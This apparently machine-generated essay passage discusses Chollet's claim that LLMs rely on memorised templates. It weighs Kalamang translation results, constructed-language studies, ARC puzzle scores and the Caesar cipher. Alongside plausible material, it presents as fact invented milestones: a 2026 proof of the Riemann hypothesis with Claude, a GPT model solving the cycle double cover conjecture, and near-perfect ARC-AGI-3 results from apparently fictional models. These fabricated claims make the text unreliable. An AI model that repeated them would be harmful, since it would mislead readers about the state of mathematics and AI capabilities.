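Chollet could call the same skill a template. The prompts always had much the same layout, so a fixed routine of looking up each word, finding a similar sentence and copying its structure would suit them. Such a routine would rely more on the dictionary and the parallel examples than on the grammar passages, and so did the model. In matched runs, removing the dictionary lowered the Kalamang score by 8.4 points, removing the parallel examples lowered it by 7.3, and removing the grammar passages lowered it by only 1.5.

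The two readings are compatible, because a routine that accepts the words and sentence patterns of any language is also a way of learning languages. They differ on how far the skill extends, and these results don't show that it includes working from unfamiliar rules.

### Have newer models read the book?

Kalamang has become a less reliable test of novelty over time. *SIEVE* (2026), another study that uses the benchmark, describes the Kalamang material on the internet as essentially one grammar book. The benchmark relies on that same book, and a recent model's training data could include both the book and the test sentences, which appear in Visser's online dictionary. *SIEVE* leaves sample questions out of its appendix to avoid making such contamination more likely.

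Before their extra training, the two small models that Šnajdr and colleagues used scored about 15 when translating into Kalamang without any materials, which suggests they had memorised little of it. Even after that training, Qwen without materials translated a sentence meaning "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold" as "Rustam sees and hears the sound," getting only the name right. But larger models can memorise more, so these results don't rule out memorisation in the leading models. A high Kalamang score from a new model would mean little without its score on the same sentences without materials.

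### Invented languages with unfamiliar rules

A constructed language avoids this problem if its makers keep it out of training data, and they can also give it a combination of rules found in no natural language. *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a language, Camlang, which has a grammar book and a dictionary. The researchers translated common-sense questions into Camlang and asked people and models to answer them using the two books. People got 87% right, while GPT-5 got 47% and the other models did worse. On the same kind of question in English, GPT-5 got 98%.

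The researchers found that most correct answers came from matching individual words rather than working out the grammar. GPT-5 showed some grammatical understanding, but not the systematic command that people acquired. This supports the weak version of Chollet's claim, because the human results show that the books contained enough information to learn the grammar. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the gap may well have changed.

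Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, found more success with written rules. They described fictional languages to several models and gave no example outputs, so the models had nothing to copy. One task was to translate between two invented systems that use the same endings for different tenses. The ending *-qw* marks the past in one and the future in the other, so a model that repeats it gets the tense wrong. The task involved about 15 such constraints, and a Qwen model that reasoned before answering sometimes matched the answer key exactly.

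Even occasional exact matches are hard to explain as filling in vocabulary, and they count against the strong claim. The models did much worse on a similar task that used mostly numbers and punctuation instead of letters. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the reasoning Qwen model's median score was 0.65 and GPT-4o's was 0.06. The second task had slightly more constraints, but the researchers attribute much of the drop to its unfamiliar symbols.

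In *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, Taguchi and Sproat (2025) asked models to rearrange and mark up English sentences according to the rules of a specified grammar. Far fewer languages put the object first and the subject last than put the verb last, but the rarer order should be no harder to apply. Overall, the models handled common grammatical patterns notably better than rare ones, as Chollet's account predicts. However, the rarest grammar in the test also had complicated word forms, which could make it harder regardless of its rarity.

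## Chollet's evidence from puzzles and ciphers, then and now

In the interview with Patel, Chollet's main evidence about LLMs came from his ARC grid puzzles and a simple cipher, not from translation. He thought the puzzles and the cipher both showed that LLMs fail once a task departs from what they have memorised.

### How an ARC puzzle works

An ARC puzzle consists of a few example pairs of grids, each with an input and an output, and one new input. The solver must work out the rule from the examples and produce the missing output. Each cell contains one of ten symbols, which people see as colours and LLMs usually receive as digits. The puzzle below is smaller than a typical ARC puzzle but works the same way, with 0 for an empty cell:

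$$\text{Example 1:}\quad\begin{bmatrix}0&3&0\\0&0&0\\5&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\5&3&0\end{bmatrix}$$

$$\text{Example 2:}\quad\begin{bmatrix}4&0&0\\0&0&7\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\4&0&7\end{bmatrix}$$

$$\text{Test:}\quad\begin{bmatrix}0&2&0\\6&0&0\\0&8&0\end{bmatrix}\rightarrow\;?$$

In both examples, every number falls to the bottom of its column. In the test grid the 2 and the 8 share a column, and neither example covers that case. Most people would picture falling blocks and leave the 2 resting on the 8:

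$$\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&2&0\\6&8&0\end{bmatrix}$$

This takes only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the way objects move, which he says children have by the age of four. A programmer could write the rule in a few lines of Python. Chollet told Patel that this is true of every ARC puzzle, and that LLMs struggle because each puzzle needs a different program.

His argument about Kalamang then runs:

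1. A model that could build new procedures would solve ARC puzzles.
2. LLMs do not solve them.
3. So LLMs cannot build new procedures.
4. So Gemini must have translated Kalamang in some other way, presumably with a template it already had.

### Could a model learn a language and fail at grids?

Step 1 is somewhat persuasive. A Kalamang translator has to handle hundreds of words, a set of endings and an unfamiliar word order, while the puzzle above has one rule. If a model can learn the language from its prompt, it seems strange that it can't learn that numbers fall. Chollet also rejected the suspicion that LLMs simply cannot read grids. He told Patel that an LLM fine-tuned on some ARC puzzles does well on small variations of them, so it must be able to read the input.

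But the fine-tuning may have taught the model to read grids. And a task that needs less knowledge is not necessarily easier for an LLM, because knowledge is what LLMs have most of.

ARC is also scored more strictly than the Kalamang test. A grid with one wrong cell gets no credit, whereas a translation scored with chrF gets credit for every matching sequence of characters. Gemini would have scored far lower on Kalamang if only translations identical to the reference had counted.

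There is also direct evidence that a system can be good at grid puzzles without being good at other tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that programs that simply tried one candidate solution after another had reached up to 50% on ARC years earlier. That is far above any LLM of the time, yet nobody would expect such a program to translate anything.

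The opposite case appeared in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but it scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer version of ARC made up of small games, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026). In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributes much of the failure to how testers ran the model. With the two settings enabled, Sol could keep its earlier reasoning and compress long histories, and it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

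The 2024 puzzles had no moves to remember, so this fault cannot explain that year's low scores. But it shows that a model can fail at grid tasks for reasons other than an inability to adapt.

Patel had a different objection, that generalization is a matter of degree in people as well as models. Some people do badly on such puzzles, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. He pointed out that Jack Cole, an ARC competitor, had scored 35% with a model of 240 million weights, tiny by the standards of 2024, and asked why larger models wouldn't score higher.

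Chollet replied that Cole had trained his model on millions of artificial ARC-like puzzles and then fine-tuned it again on each test puzzle. Without the fine-tuning on test puzzles, it scored 1 or 2%. This is a good answer about Cole's model, since a child who has never seen such a puzzle does far better. But when Patel said that LLMs were already covering the earliest part of the spectrum, Chollet answered "I think so". If that is right, step 3 should be weakened to the claim that LLMs build new procedures poorly, and they could still be able to translate short Kalamang sentences.

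### What happened to the scores

In mid-2024, step 2 was true of LLMs as people ordinarily used them. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5%. Competitors did better with systems built specially for the puzzles, raising the best score on the private test set from 33% to 55.5% during the year, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues reported in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024).

In June 2024, Chollet told Patel that he was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would reach 80% within a year. That December, OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7%. With about 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%.

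Chollet accepted the result. He wrote in ARC Prize's analysis that adapting to novelty requires recombining known functions into a new program. LLMs had long lacked this ability, he wrote, but "the o series of models fixes that." He denied that o3 had merely applied brute force, but said it was not yet as general as a person because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

He changed his mind much less about ordinary LLMs. In the same analysis he said that they store small programs, which they fetch and run, and that no amount of extra computing would have got GPT-4 to o3's score. He credited o3's success to a search through possible chains of reasoning. This fits his earlier remark to Patel that the way forward was to combine search with the intuitions of a neural network.

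It also makes his theory harder to refute, since he can classify any LLM that succeeds as an LLM plus search. Chollet admitted that he was speculating about how o3 worked. If o3 was essentially an LLM that had learned to write out its steps, then LLMs can build new procedures when they have room to work through them.

### Training on similar puzzles

Chollet had warned Patel that a high score might not mean much, because a developer could train a model on millions or billions of ARC-like puzzles until some overlapped with the test. The model would then be relying on memory.

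The forum writer egg syntax objected that this lets Chollet treat bad ARC scores as evidence against LLMs while dismissing good ones. Good and bad scores should both count as evidence if ARC measures the ability to reason about new problems, and neither should if it doesn't.

The objection goes a little too far. A teacher can learn a lot from an exam about the pupils who fail it, even if she learns nothing about a pupil who saw the questions beforehand. Chollet needed to say in advance what would count as seeing the questions, and he largely did. He told Patel that generating millions of puzzles to anticipate the test would be cheating, but that using a program for running code and doing a modest amount of training to give a model core knowledge were legitimate.

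By that standard, o3's result looks fair. OpenAI said it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, about 300 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the following year's competition, says that set is meant to show the format and let systems learn core knowledge. But OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training. Chollet did not cite any of this as a reason to dismiss the score, so he was fairer to o3 than he had been to Gemini.

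### The newer versions of ARC

ARC Prize has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the original format. In December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on it, and the winning competition entry scored 24%, according to ARC Prize (2025). A year later four competition entries passed 85% and the best reached 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

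Competition entries are weaker evidence about LLMs in general, because competitors build them for these puzzles and Chollet's warning may apply to some of them. One entry, a model with 76 million weights trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, which is close to Opus 4.5's score on a different set of puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests something closer to learning in an unfamiliar place. The model sees a grid and a list of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to act to find out what the objects are, what its actions do and how to win. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than a person playing for the first time. The best verified score at launch was 0.51%.

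By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed the test, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores still depend heavily on the set-up. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the alternative preserves its reasoning between moves:

| Model | Results published | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
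| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not reported |

How Astra played matters as much as its score. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into sets of logical rules and devised its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Working out the rules of a new game and writing them down in its own notation is very close to what Chollet means by program synthesis, even if OpenAI had trained it on similar games.

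The strong claim that LLMs cannot adapt to anything new is therefore very hard to defend for current models. The next version of ARC Prize's benchmark, due in early 2027, will test whether models can invent new ideas rather than apply known ones.

In 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Faisal reports that ARC Prize took this as a sign that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them, and said the proof drew on the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, including planning and exploration.

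### The Caesar cipher

Chollet's other example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, "dog" becomes "grj", and with a shift of nine it becomes "mxp". Chollet told Patel that LLMs could manage shifts such as three and five, which are common in examples online, but would fail with an arbitrary number like nine. He concluded that they had memorised particular cases rather than learned the general method.

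The cipher test has an advantage over ARC because the method is the same for every shift, so a difference in accuracy would have to come from familiarity. LLMs read text in chunks rather than single letters, which makes any cipher awkward for them, but this affects a shift of three as much as a shift of nine. A model could also produce a nine-letter shift by applying a three-letter shift three times. If it can do the three-letter shift but not the nine-letter one, it is failing to combine steps it already knows.

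However, Chollet gave no test results, and he was describing the LLMs of mid-2024. Models that write out their reasoning can work through the alphabet letter by letter, so a failure by a model such as GPT-4o would be little evidence that they would fail too.

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a forum post from 2024, describes a similar, earlier comparison in which LLMs had to plan how to rearrange coloured blocks. The models did badly, and when researchers disguised the same problems in unfamiliar words, even the largest models solved almost none. This looks like good evidence for Chollet, though one version made the problem harder to follow by saying that an object could "feast" another object, which goes against ordinary English.

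A few months later, the post's author added a correction saying that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had done much better on both the plain and the disguised problems. The author now thought it significantly more likely that LLMs could reason in general. So here too, a weakness that Chollet's theory explained well shrank when models began to reason at length.

### What later models can tell us about Gemini 1.5

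Chollet had no separate evidence about how Gemini translated Kalamang. He inferred that it used a template because he believed LLMs could do nothing else. Some LLMs can now work out the rules of unfamiliar games, so that inference no longer holds. To defend the claim that Gemini used a template, he would need evidence about Gemini 1.5 itself or about models much like it.

Patel likewise cannot use the later successes to show that Gemini 1.5 Pro was building new procedures in February 2024, even if a model does so in 2026. Gemini 1.5 Pro came out before o1 and o3, and Astra's training differs from Gemini's in ways that neither company has fully disclosed.

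GPT-4o is a closer comparison because it came out three months after Gemini 1.5 Pro, and its 5% score on ARC supports Chollet's claim. But Greenblatt reached 50% with the same model, which suggests that the lower score understated what it could work out from examples. Gemini may have had similar abilities that ARC did not reveal.
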